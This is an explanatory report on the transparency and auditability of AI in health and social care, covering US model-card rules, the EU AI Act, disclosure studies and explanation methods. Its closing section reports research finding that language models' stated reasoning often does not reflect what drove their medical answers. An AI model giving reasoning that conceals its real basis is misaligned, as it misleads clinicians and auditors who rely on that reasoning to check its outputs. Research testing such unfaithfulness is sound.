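# Transparency and auditability of AI in health and social care: what they require in practice

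## What transparency and auditability mean, and who needs them

Hospitals, councils and care providers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, write up consultations, estimate risks and work out how much support a person should get. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised nearly seven hundred AI devices by October 2023 (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*). In Australian social care, an algorithm sorts older people into funding levels. Since the outputs affect people's treatment, safety and money, developers (who build the systems), deployers (the organisations that use them) and regulators commonly say that the systems should be transparent and auditable. Roughly, transparency concerns what people learn about a system, and auditability concerns whether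 an outsider can check what it did.

Beyond that rough sense, usage varies. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) examines ten European Union laws that require transparency and finds that none defines it. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts international and EU documents on diagnostic AI by theme, placing traceability under comprehensibility, transparency under disclosure, and external auditability under reliability. The American Medical Informatics Association takes "interpretability" to mean plausible reasoning for a decision, according to the summary in *Ethical issues of the use of AI-driven mobile apps for education*. That definition would worry an auditor, because a plausible reason can be false.

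### A constructed example: going home from hospital

This case and the tool in it are invented. Mrs Hale is 84 and about to go home after a hip fracture. A discharge nurse talks with her for twenty minutes about how she manages. A tool records and transcribes the conversation. A language model (a model trained on text that produces text from an instruction and context) condenses the transcript into a one-page summary. The tool then scores her risk of falling and proposes a weekly number of hours of council-funded home care.

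Mrs Hale said that her daughter comes on Sundays, but the summary records daily visits. The tool proposes four hours a week, and the nurse, who has six other discharges that afternoon, accepts the plan.

### The terms, and how they come apart

Transparency means giving a named audience the information about an AI system that it needs for a task, in a form it can use. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way a model turns inputs into outputs. If the falls score adds two points for an earlier fall and one for a sedative, the nurse can redo it on paper, but if it comes from a neural network with millions of numerical weights, even the developer may be unable to follow it. An explanation gives a person a reason why a system produced a particular output, and it is faithful if that reason is what actually drove the output. A well-written explanation can still be unfaithful, for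 example if it attributed the tool's proposal of four hours to Mrs Hale being steady on her feet when the number came from her daughter's supposed daily visits.

Traceability means being able to follow an output back to the data, model version and human actions that produced it. It depends on logs, the time-ordered records that a system writes of its own inputs, steps and outputs. A system is auditable when it and its records let someone other than its operator check what it did against a stated standard. An audit is that check, with criteria, evidence, findings and someone obliged to respond. Accountability is a relationship between people or organisations. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes several definitions, including one by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify its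 conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The paper's own framework builds on a later reworking by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, which separates the forum from the principal, the party that delegated the task. In healthcare the principal is the patient.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. OpenAI published its speech recognition model Whisper, so anyone can download and examine it. Nabla built a tool on Whisper for transcribing medical visits, and more than 30,000 clinicians had started using it by late 2024. According to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Nabla's chief technology officer said the tool erases the original audio for "data safety reasons". Deleting recordings does protect privacy, but it also means nobody can later check a transcript against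 what the patient said. Nabla replied that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, partly to suppress invented text. That may well have reduced the errors, but it doesn't help anyone verify a particular note, and the model in use is no longer quite the published one.

A system can be auditable without being transparent. For example, a hospital might run a neural network on chest X-rays and store every image, score and model version, along with what the radiologist did next. No one can follow how the network arrives at a score, but an outside checker can still count the missed tumours, compare men with women, and see whether the miss rate changed after an update. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability so that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. They add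 that transparency and explainability both help an audit. That seems right, because a checker who finds that the hospital's network misses more tumours in women will struggle to say why.

Australia provides a third kind of case, in which the obstacle was inadequate public information from the government health department. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm in the country's Integrated Assessment Tool as rules-based, so anyone with the rules could in principle work out a result by hand. Yet in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates how federal agencies treat the public, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately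 explain how assessment inputs produce results. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman's report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a result.

### Transparent to whom, about what, for which task

The Ombudsman's doubt can apply to any disclosure. The department's release may satisfy a journalist who wants a general idea of how the tool works, but it satisfies a statistician only if they can reproduce the results. The statement "The system is transparent" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies who it is transparent to, what about it they can see, and what they need to do with that information.

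Even high-level guidance differs on these points. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* reports that the World Health Organization wants information published before deployment so that the public can debate the technology, while the European Commission's expert group on AI asks for documentation of a system's intended use, data, model and constraints. Kiseleva and colleagues divide transparency into questions of who owes it to whom, about what, when, how and why. They also use the European Parliament's distinction between the transparency of an algorithm and the transparency of its use. This distinction matters in practice because a hospital that cannot explain the neural network it uses to predict falls can still say which patients' data trained it, who reads the score, and how often staff overrule it.

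The FDA asked several audiences about this at a public workshop in October 2021. Shick and colleagues report that healthcare providers asked for labelling that covers intended use and performance in different populations, information on how a device fits the clinical workflow, and notice when its performance changes. The providers did not want to have to review each device in depth. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* reports a similar argument, that clinicians may not need a detailed explanation of a validated prediction if they know the major components that affect it.

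Patients at the workshop wanted to know whether a device would inform their clinician's decision or replace it. Kiseleva and colleagues propose telling patients that AI is in use, what the alternatives are, what the AI is for, how accurate it has proved, how much weight its output carries, and which of their data it used. They would leave out much else, just as a doctor prescribing a medicine explains the reason for it and the side effects but not the chemical formula, which would not help the patient decide.

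Payors, the insurers and public bodies that fund care, asked for assurance that a device performs across different sites and populations. Hospitals choosing a product have a similar concern. Manufacturers wanted their proprietary interests respected in any disclosure. This is easier when they disclose information to a regulator, who can read confidential files, than when they disclose it to the public.

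The table of needs that Shick and colleagues drew up from the workshop does not include auditors or incident investigators. Both work mainly from records, and a label is of limited use to them. An auditor looks across many cases for departures from a standard, while an investigator reconstructs a single case in as much detail as the surviving records allow.

For the constructed discharge tool, the needs might look like this:

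| Audience | Task | What they would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse or home-care worker | Accept, correct or question the plan | That software wrote the summary; which facts drove the four hours; for which patients the falls score does badly; how to fix a mistake |
| Mrs Hale and her daughter | Understand the plan, agree or object | That a tool proposed the hours; what it recorded about help at home; who made the decision; how to challenge it |
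| Buyer (hospital or council) | Choose a product and agree a contract | How the tool performs on patients like its own; which records the contract lets the buyer keep and inspect |
| Regulator | Allow the tool on the market and keep watch on it | Intended use; test evidence; known risks; every change since authorisation |
| Auditor | Check a period's discharges against a standard | The standard; a complete list of cases; the records from each step; a way to rerun the tool |
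| Incident investigator | Find out why this plan went wrong | The audio, transcript, summary and score; the model versions in use that day; what the nurse saw and did |

The example of the daughter's Sunday visits shows why one document cannot serve all six. Mrs Hale would quickly spot the error if someone showed her the summary in plain words. The investigator needs the audio to find out whether the error came from the transcription or the summary. The buyer is right to want a published accuracy figure, but it would not help Mrs Hale or the investigator.

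### Two accounts of transparency

Workshop participants generally accepted a working definition of transparency as the degree to which someone clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to its stakeholders. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Shick and colleagues apply the definition both to how a developer made the device and to a specific output. Because the definition requires communication, a log that sits unread on a hospital server does not make a device more transparent.

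Kiseleva and colleagues define transparency more broadly, as a legal principle and a "way of thinking" that applies throughout a system's life. Auditability is one of the measures that achieve it, alongside traceability, explainability, interpretability, documentation, record-keeping, data governance and the provision of information. They model this on EU data protection law, which has a general principle of transparency and specific duties under it. They also divide transparency into three layers: insider (developers understanding their own system), internal (developers towards health professionals) and external (health professionals towards patients). Each layer depends on the one before, so a nurse cannot explain a system to a patient if the developer has not explained it to the nurse. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* still uses these three layers.

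There is a good argument for using "transparency" as an umbrella term. If it meant only explaining the algorithm, the developer of an opaque model could do little about it. The broader meaning gives that developer plenty to do and everyone in the chain a share of the duty. But it also allows a developer who keeps excellent internal logs and gives outsiders no access to call the system transparent, as can one who publishes everything and keeps no records. These two failures need different remedies, and using one word for both makes them hard to tell apart.

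In the rest of this report, transparency has the narrower sense, close to the FDA workshop's but with the audience and task always named. Auditability is a separate property, a distinction Verma and colleagues also make. The layers described by Kiseleva and colleagues are still useful because they show where information has to come from before it can reach a patient.

### Four conditions for auditability

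The first condition is a standard to check against. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) develops this condition for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. A claim like "our agent is safe" can't be audited because it doesn't specify what would count against it. Zhao considers a claim auditable once it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The idea comes from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job. Suppose Mrs Hale's hospital announces that a clinician checks every care plan. An auditable version would be that, for every discharge in March, a named clinician opened the summary and confirmed the hours before the plan went to the council,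 as version 3 of the discharge policy requires.

Meeting a standard does not make a system good. Mrs Hale's plan would pass because her nurse opened the summary and confirmed the hours. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats auditability as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

The second requirement is sufficient records. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (Chng, Tern and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit trail" in its medical informatics sense, a record of input and output values and of changes in the model's performance and state. Which records suffice depends on the standard being checked. A time-stamped entry may be enough to check that the nurse confirmed the plan. To check that the summary contains nothing Mrs Hale did not say, the auditor needs the recording, and if the tool has deleted it, the correct verdict is the one Zhao calls undecidable.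 Zhao also asks who wrote each record, because a system's reports on its own conduct are weak evidence.

The third condition is access, because records are useless to a checker who cannot reach them. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* describes access as including detailed documentation, technical interfaces through which outsiders can query the system, terms of use that permit them to do so, and staff at the developer who can explain the system's logic to auditors. Auditors should be able to try typical and atypical cases. With the discharge tool, they might change "daily" to "on Sundays" and see whether the four hours change. If the hospital holds the summaries and the developer holds the old model versions, auditors need access to both to run the test.

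The fourth condition is that someone must be obliged to act on the result. Zhao treats responsibility as a separate judgment, and strictly speaking a system can be checkable even if nobody has to respond, but the Australian tool shows why the condition belongs on the list. Formally, human officials called "assessment delegates" decide a person's classification level, in accordance with criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, according to an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). But the Ombudsman found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended giving delegates that power. According to EconoTimes, the department only "noted" this proposal and referred to a more limited way of escalating complex cases.

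Bagave and colleagues see a related weakness in healthcare AI generally, where the people who collect the data, those who build the model and those who treat the patient answer to different authorities, and no body oversees the whole process. In Mrs Hale's case, the nurse can correct one summary, the developer can change the model that wrote it, and the council can restore the hours. Unless the three have agreed beforehand who responds to an auditor's finding, each has some reason to wait for the others.

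## What developers disclose about their systems

A hospital considering a discharge tool like Mrs Hale's has no records of its own to examine yet, so it depends on what the developer writes. The usual format is the model card, a short structured description of a model's purpose, data and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The United States wrote a version of the model card into regulation in January 2024, in a rule called HTI-1, but decided in October 2026 to withdraw the requirement.

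### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021, according to survey figures ONC gives in the Federal Register (2025). From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. ONC's guide for developers (2024) describes these as information about a tool's design, development, testing and evaluation, and about how people should use it.

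A tool counts as predictive if it learned from data how to produce its outputs. ONC's examples include scores for the risk of sepsis or readmission, and language models that draft clinical notes. For decision support that applies rules written in advance, developers had to disclose only 13 attributes. The falls score in the discharge example would have needed only those 13 if a committee of geriatricians had assigned two points for an earlier fall and one for a sedative. If the developer had instead trained the score on past patients, it would have counted as predictive.

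The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), arranges the 31 attributes in nine groups. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for some of these attributes for the falls score.

| Group and number of fields | What the developer describes | Falls score (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details and output (4) | Name and contact details; who funded development; the value the tool produces; the type of output | Probability of a fall within 90 days; a prediction |
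| Purpose (4) | Intended use, patients and users; intended role in the decision | Patients over 65 leaving hospital; for discharge nurses; informs the care plan |
| Cautioned uses (2) | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | Not for people with advanced dementia |
| Development (4) | Who was in the training data; which demographic, social and health-status variables the tool uses; how representative the data are; how relevant to the intended setting | 41,000 discharges from three city hospitals; uses age and sex |
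| Fairness process (2) | How the developer tried to make outputs fair; steps against bias | Compared error rates for men and women |
| External validation (4) | Where the tool faced data from elsewhere; who tested it; on whom; how | Not available |
| Performance (5) | Validity and fairness in data from the training source; the same in outside data; studies of effects on outcomes | Flags 71% of patients who fall and 24% of those who do not; no outside results |
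| Maintenance (4) | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for both in local data | Yearly check; no local results |
| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | Once a year |

A careful buyer could learn quite a lot from this card. All the training data came from city hospitals and nobody has tested the score elsewhere, so a rural hospital could only guess how well it would work for its own patients. From the performance figures, the buyer can calculate that if 10 in every 100 discharged patients fall within 90 days, the score flags about 7 of them and about 22 of the 90 who do not fall, so roughly three in four warnings are false alarms. The developer meant the score to inform a nurse's plan, so the buyer might also ask whether a tool that uses it to propose weekly hours still fits that purpose.

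Buyers could not necessarily trust the entries. Developers attested to their certifying body that they met the requirement, but according to ONC's guide, there was no test procedure, and the aim was not to approve tools or guarantee their quality. For several fields, including external validation and results in local data, the regulation allowed the software to show that no information was available. An honest entry of this kind is still useful because the buyer learns that the evidence is missing.

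Only developers of certified record software had to fill in the card, and only for tools they supplied as part of their product. The requirement did not cover models that a hospital built itself or bought separately from another company, although the record software had to provide fields where the hospital could document them. The developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, set rules for handling the data, and publish a summary of what they did.

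### Why the United States is dropping the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing both the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more. It keeps the decision support criterion but shortens it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the shortened criterion no longer includes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, or the risk-management practices.

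ONC states in the opening of its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it aims to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, summarises ONC's reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole of HTI-5, not from dropping the cards alone. Pennic gives this figure as the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity.

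In the proposed rule, ONC gives no count to support the statement that clinicians rarely opened the cards. It relies on developers of certified software, who had reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. ONC adds that it has "no publicly available evidence" of a single doctor, nurse or administrator opening or editing one, but this lack of data does not show that nobody looked. Record software can count such events. ONC does cite developers' own usage figures elsewhere in the same Federal Register document, where it argues for removing a different criterion. Those figures include 66 million medications that customers of the record company Epic had reconciled against outside records.

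The developers who said that clinicians had no time for the cards were probably right, although they were also the companies that had to produce them. Healthcare providers said at the FDA's 2021 workshop that they did not want to review each device in depth, and a nurse with six more discharges to arrange is unlikely to read 31 fields about a falls score. ONC cites a letter from the developers' trade body, the EHR Association. After the final rule came out, the association said it was pleased to see a number of its recommendations adopted (EHR Association, 2026).

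But clinicians may never have been the main readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed removing the cards, and that some argued the real audience was hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The original design fits this reading fairly well, since the software had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", who could be AI committee members as easily as ward staff. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a professional society for health information technology, notes that a link to a plain-language description was enough. ONC also expected HTI-1 to lead healthcare organisations to choose more accurate tools, with savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone. If the cards were supposed to work by informing those choices, how often nurses opened them is weak evidence of whether they worked.

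In its proposal, ONC considered organisations as well as clinicians. It said it had found no published research showing that the attributes improved how organisations evaluate AI, and no evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. The lack of evidence is a fair objection to a requirement that costs money to meet. However, the first cards reached hospitals at the start of 2025 and the proposal came out that December, which left hardly any time to study purchasing decisions, let alone patients' outcomes.

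There is a little evidence on the other side. *ONC HTI-1*, a guide to governing clinical AI, puts the source attributes on its checklist for taking in a new clinical tool, and reports that several major academic medical centres adopted the model card standard because of the rule. So some governance teams did want this information. Whether it changed what they bought is unknown. (The same guide tells hospitals that they owe the 31 attributes for models they build themselves, which conflicts with ONC's own account of who had to supply them.)

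ONC further argued that the requirement treated companies unevenly. ONC's authority covers only certified software, so a record company had to document its sepsis alert while a separate AI company selling a similar alert did not. Under HTI-5, neither company would have to provide a model card. ONC also made a political argument, citing a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which told agencies to review measures taken under the previous administration's AI policy.

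Nonalgorithmic notes that leaving safety to other regulators would miss many decision-support tools inside health record software, because the FDA does not review them as devices. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left.

### What a hospital can still ask for

A hospital can still ask for the same information itself. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* says of the proposed cuts in general that contracts, customers and other regulations may still require what certification no longer covers. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update.

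For the falls score, such a clause could require the developer to complete every field before signature, say when it expects to fill any remaining blanks, and reissue the card whenever the model changes. It could also give the hospital the right to test the score on a sample of its own past discharges. That would be more useful to the rural hospital than anything the developer could write on the card, because the hospital most needs to know how the score performs on its own patients.

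Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to monitor the tools themselves, because no federal certification rule will now require the developer to do it. It advises them to record how often staff override or reverse an output, which a card written before launch cannot include. Its example is a Medicare pilot of prior authorisation, in which AI helps decide before treatment whether Medicare will pay. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%.

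Contracts have drawbacks compared with regulation. A large hospital group can insist on its terms, but a small hospital or home-care agency may have to accept the developer's. Contractual disclosures may also stay private and follow whatever format the parties agreed on. ONC had hoped that the attributes would become an industry-wide baseline that buyers could use to compare products. Buyers could recreate that baseline by all asking for the same 31 fields, which would take little effort because the list already exists.

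### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavier documentation duties on "providers" (its word for developers) of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, go far beyond a model card. They include the system's architecture and general logic, the main design choices, where the training data came from and how the provider prepared it, test reports, the risk-management system, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess whether a product complies with the law, and Article 11 does not give hospitals or the public a right to see it.

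Article 13 is the one written for deployers. It requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover:

- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy the provider has tested
- foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
- how to interpret the output, and the measures for human oversight
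- maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs that the Act requires the system to keep.

Much of this overlaps with the American card, though it has no equivalent of the card's field on who funded the tool. Article 13 goes further in one respect, because as well as supplying instructions, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Complete instructions may not be enough to comply if a discharge nurse cannot tell what a falls score of 0.4 means for a care plan.

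None of these duties applies yet. They were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second, which covers medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, medical device makers must still provide the technical documentation and instructions for use that EU device law has long required, but that law was not written with training data or performance across groups in mind.

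The later date may not apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations that would also stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to devices. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. However, Articles 11 and 13 would no longer bind device makers directly, and the information hospitals received would depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

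### Which social care uses count as high-risk

The Act has no social care category. A tool used in social care can qualify as high-risk by only two routes, and much care technology qualifies by neither.

One route is through public services. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If Mrs Hale lived in an EU country, the part of the tool that proposes her council-funded hours would very probably fall into this category. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour. Because the tool profiles people when it estimates their care needs, a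 developer could not claim the exemption by arguing that the proposal is only preparatory until a nurse confirms it.

AI is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment. Whether the falls score is a medical device would depend on the purpose its developer declares. It looks like one if it is sold for preventing injury in individual patients, but not if it is sold for planning staff numbers.

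A private care home that uses a language model to summarise daily notes, or software to plan its visits, usually falls outside both categories, even though a bad summary can harm a resident. The same is true of a private home-care agency that uses AI to decide how many hours to sell to a client who pays for them. A separate article requires a companion chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, but the chatbot does not become high-risk merely because its users are old or frail.

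The Act's definition of AI also leaves a gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A rules-based algorithm like the one in Australia's aged care assessment tool would therefore probably fall outside the Act if an EU country used it, even though it is used for the same kind of decision as setting the hours in Mrs Hale's plan.

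### What developers publish in practice

With the American requirement ending and the European one postponed, transparency depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is that users should be given clear, essential information. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, the data the developer used, its performance and its known limitations. The guidance also includes an example of a model card. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in final form.

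*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined the public summaries that the FDA releases when it clears or approves a device. It checked the summaries for 1,012 AI devices against 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average summary contained 3.3 of these items. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance metric. The average rose by only 0.88 items after the 2021 principles. The principles may not have caused that increase, because other things changed over those years too, including the kinds of device that companies submitted.

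These numbers describe only the public summaries. Manufacturers also send the FDA a much longer confidential file, so a device with a nearly empty summary may have been tested thoroughly. That offers some reassurance to patients who trust the FDA, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a device has been tested on patients like its own, because the FDA does not answer that question for the hospital.

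*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) assessed how much information was available on the 14 AI radiology products that were in one of the higher European risk classes and carried the CE mark, which a device needs before its maker can sell it in the EU. The researchers searched vendors' websites, scientific publications and the European device database for answers to 55 questions about each product's development, validation, ethics and limits on use. Each answer scored 1 if the information was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing. The products' totals ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%. Information was especially scarce on training data, ethical matters such as consent, and the settings and populations in which a product might perform poorly.

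The European study covered only 14 radiology products, which cannot represent all medical AI, and its percentages are not directly comparable with the American scores because the questions differ. Still, the European researchers looked everywhere a diligent buyer would, so the low scores cannot be due only to one badly designed form. All 14 products had met the same legal requirements, yet the manufacturer of the best documented product published several times as much as that of the worst, which suggests that commercial secrecy does not by itself prevent disclosure. Both studies recorded whether information was present, but could not establish whether it was correct or whether it led anyone to make a better decision.

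### Documentation that software can read

A handwritten model card can become inaccurate when the model is updated. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Tachos and colleagues (2025) propose a structured record that software can produce and read. The passport gives each model a unique identity and links it to information about where the data came from and how they were later handled, the processing steps, and the model's design, versions and test results. A companion tool gathers much of this automatically while the developers work, so they do not have to reconstruct it from memory.

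With a passport, unlike a PDF, the hospital's systems could check whether the falls model running in the discharge tool is the one listed, and warn someone if it isn't. An auditor could also search the passports of a hundred tools for every model trained without patients over 80, which would take weeks with a hundred separately written cards. The passport would not make the entries more accurate, though. Software can automatically record which dataset a developer used, but a person still has to state what the tool is for and which people it may work poorly for.

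The authors built the companion tool within ProCAncer-I, an EU-funded project on prostate cancer imaging, and demonstrated it on a model that outlines lesions in scans. The demonstration shows that software can capture such a record during development, but it did not test whether a passport helps readers. A test would need to give passports to one group of hospital buyers or auditors and ordinary documents to another, then compare how often each group spots an unsuitable or outdated model.

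## Explaining an output to the clinician or care worker who uses it

A model card or passport describes how a tool performs across many patients, but the nurse arranging Mrs Hale's discharge has to decide whether to accept one falls score and one proposal of four hours. To help with that decision, an explanation should be faithful to what drove the output and make errors easier for the nurse to notice. Researchers have mostly tested these two properties separately, and an explanation can have one without the other.

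### A falls score worked by hand

Suppose the falls score adds up points for four yes-or-no items, and a total of 4 or more counts as high risk. The items and points are invented.

| Item | Points if yes | The tool's calculation | With the correct facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fell in the past year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsteady on standing up | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a sedative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no daily visitor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
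| Total | | 3 (not high risk) | 4 (high risk) |

This is about as complete as an explanation of a score can be. The nurse can see every fact the tool used and how much each one counted, redo the addition, and work out what would happen if a fact were different. The explanation is necessarily faithful because it is the calculation itself. A nurse who remembers that the daughter comes on Sundays can also see that the tool wrongly left out a point, and that adding it moves Mrs Hale into the high-risk group.

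Even so, the table doesn't show why an earlier fall is worth two points, which depends on the developer's evidence. It also doesn't show that stopping the sedative would make Mrs Hale safer, since people who take sedatives may be frailer in other ways. The nurse would need a second rule to explain the four hours, because the table covers only the score.

Some clinicians want this kind of detail. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) quotes an intensive care clinician from an earlier interview study who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are".

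### Feature attributions and heatmaps

For a neural network, where printing the equation doesn't help, feature attribution methods offer a substitute. They use the model and one patient's data to give each input a number that estimates how far it raised or lowered the output. LIME, one widely used method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages how much adding a given input changes the output, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

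For an additive score with independent items, SHAP calculates each item's contribution by multiplying its points by the difference between the patient's value (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the average patient's. Suppose 40% of the hospital's patients fell in the past year, 50% are unsteady, 30% take a sedative and 60% have no daily visitor. The average score is then 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.7. The tool gave Mrs Hale 3, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.3 into +1.2 for her fall, −1.0 for being steady, +0.7 for the sedative and −0.6 for the supposed daily visitor.

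These numbers are correct, but they are harder to use than the table of points because they depend on the comparison group. In a hospital where nearly everyone had fallen, Mrs Hale's fall would get an attribution close to zero, although her score would be the same. Attributions lose more information with a neural network, where a sedative might matter only for people who are also unsteady, because one number per input cannot show that. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that attributions identify influential features but do not reveal the associations the model has learned.

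For images, the equivalent is a heatmap, which colours the regions of a scan that most affected the prediction. A bright patch over the lung shows the radiologist where to look but not what the model responded to there. It might have been fluid, or a tube that staff inserted because the patient was already ill.

Developers can check these methods before any clinician sees them, and Bakumenko and colleagues describe three ways to do so. First, masking an input that the explanation ranks as important should change the prediction substantially. Second, changing the model's parameters should change the explanation. If a heatmap stays the same, it is probably just tracing the edges in the picture. Third, two nearly identical patients should get similar explanations. These checks are worth making because explanations constructed after a prediction may not accurately represent the computation behind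 it (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*).

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

When asked to reason step by step about a case, a language model writes out a chain of reasoning and then an answer. Clinicians can read this more easily than a list of attributions, but the reasoning is also generated text and is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at the answer. Careful reading can't show whether it does. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so testing whether it did requires an intervention.

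The standard test is to change an input, run the model again, and see whether the output and the stated reason change together. For the discharge tool, a tester could replace "daily" with "on Sundays" in the summary:

| | The reason now mentions Sunday visits | The reason still mentions daily visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The hours change** | What a faithful explanation would produce | The visits affected the hours, but the reason conceals it |
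| **The hours stay the same** | Acceptable if the visits should not affect the hours | The reason relies on a fact that is no longer in the record |

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale test of this kind on multiple-choice medical questions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide for preventing acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer, and its reasoning still discussed the acute illness. The researchers tested 11 open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. For 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but could not calculate this figure for them because they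 had no access to the reasoning text.

The 72.9% probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. The researchers counted reasoning as unresponsive if it did not mention the new word, but good reasoning can leave out a detail that makes no difference, such as a small change in the patient's age. Repeating "acute" after the question says "chronic" is a clearer failure. Another test gives stronger evidence of a problem. When the researchers damaged the reasoning text and had the models continue from it, accuracy hardly changed. For these small models, at least, the visible reasoning seems to have contributed little to the answers.

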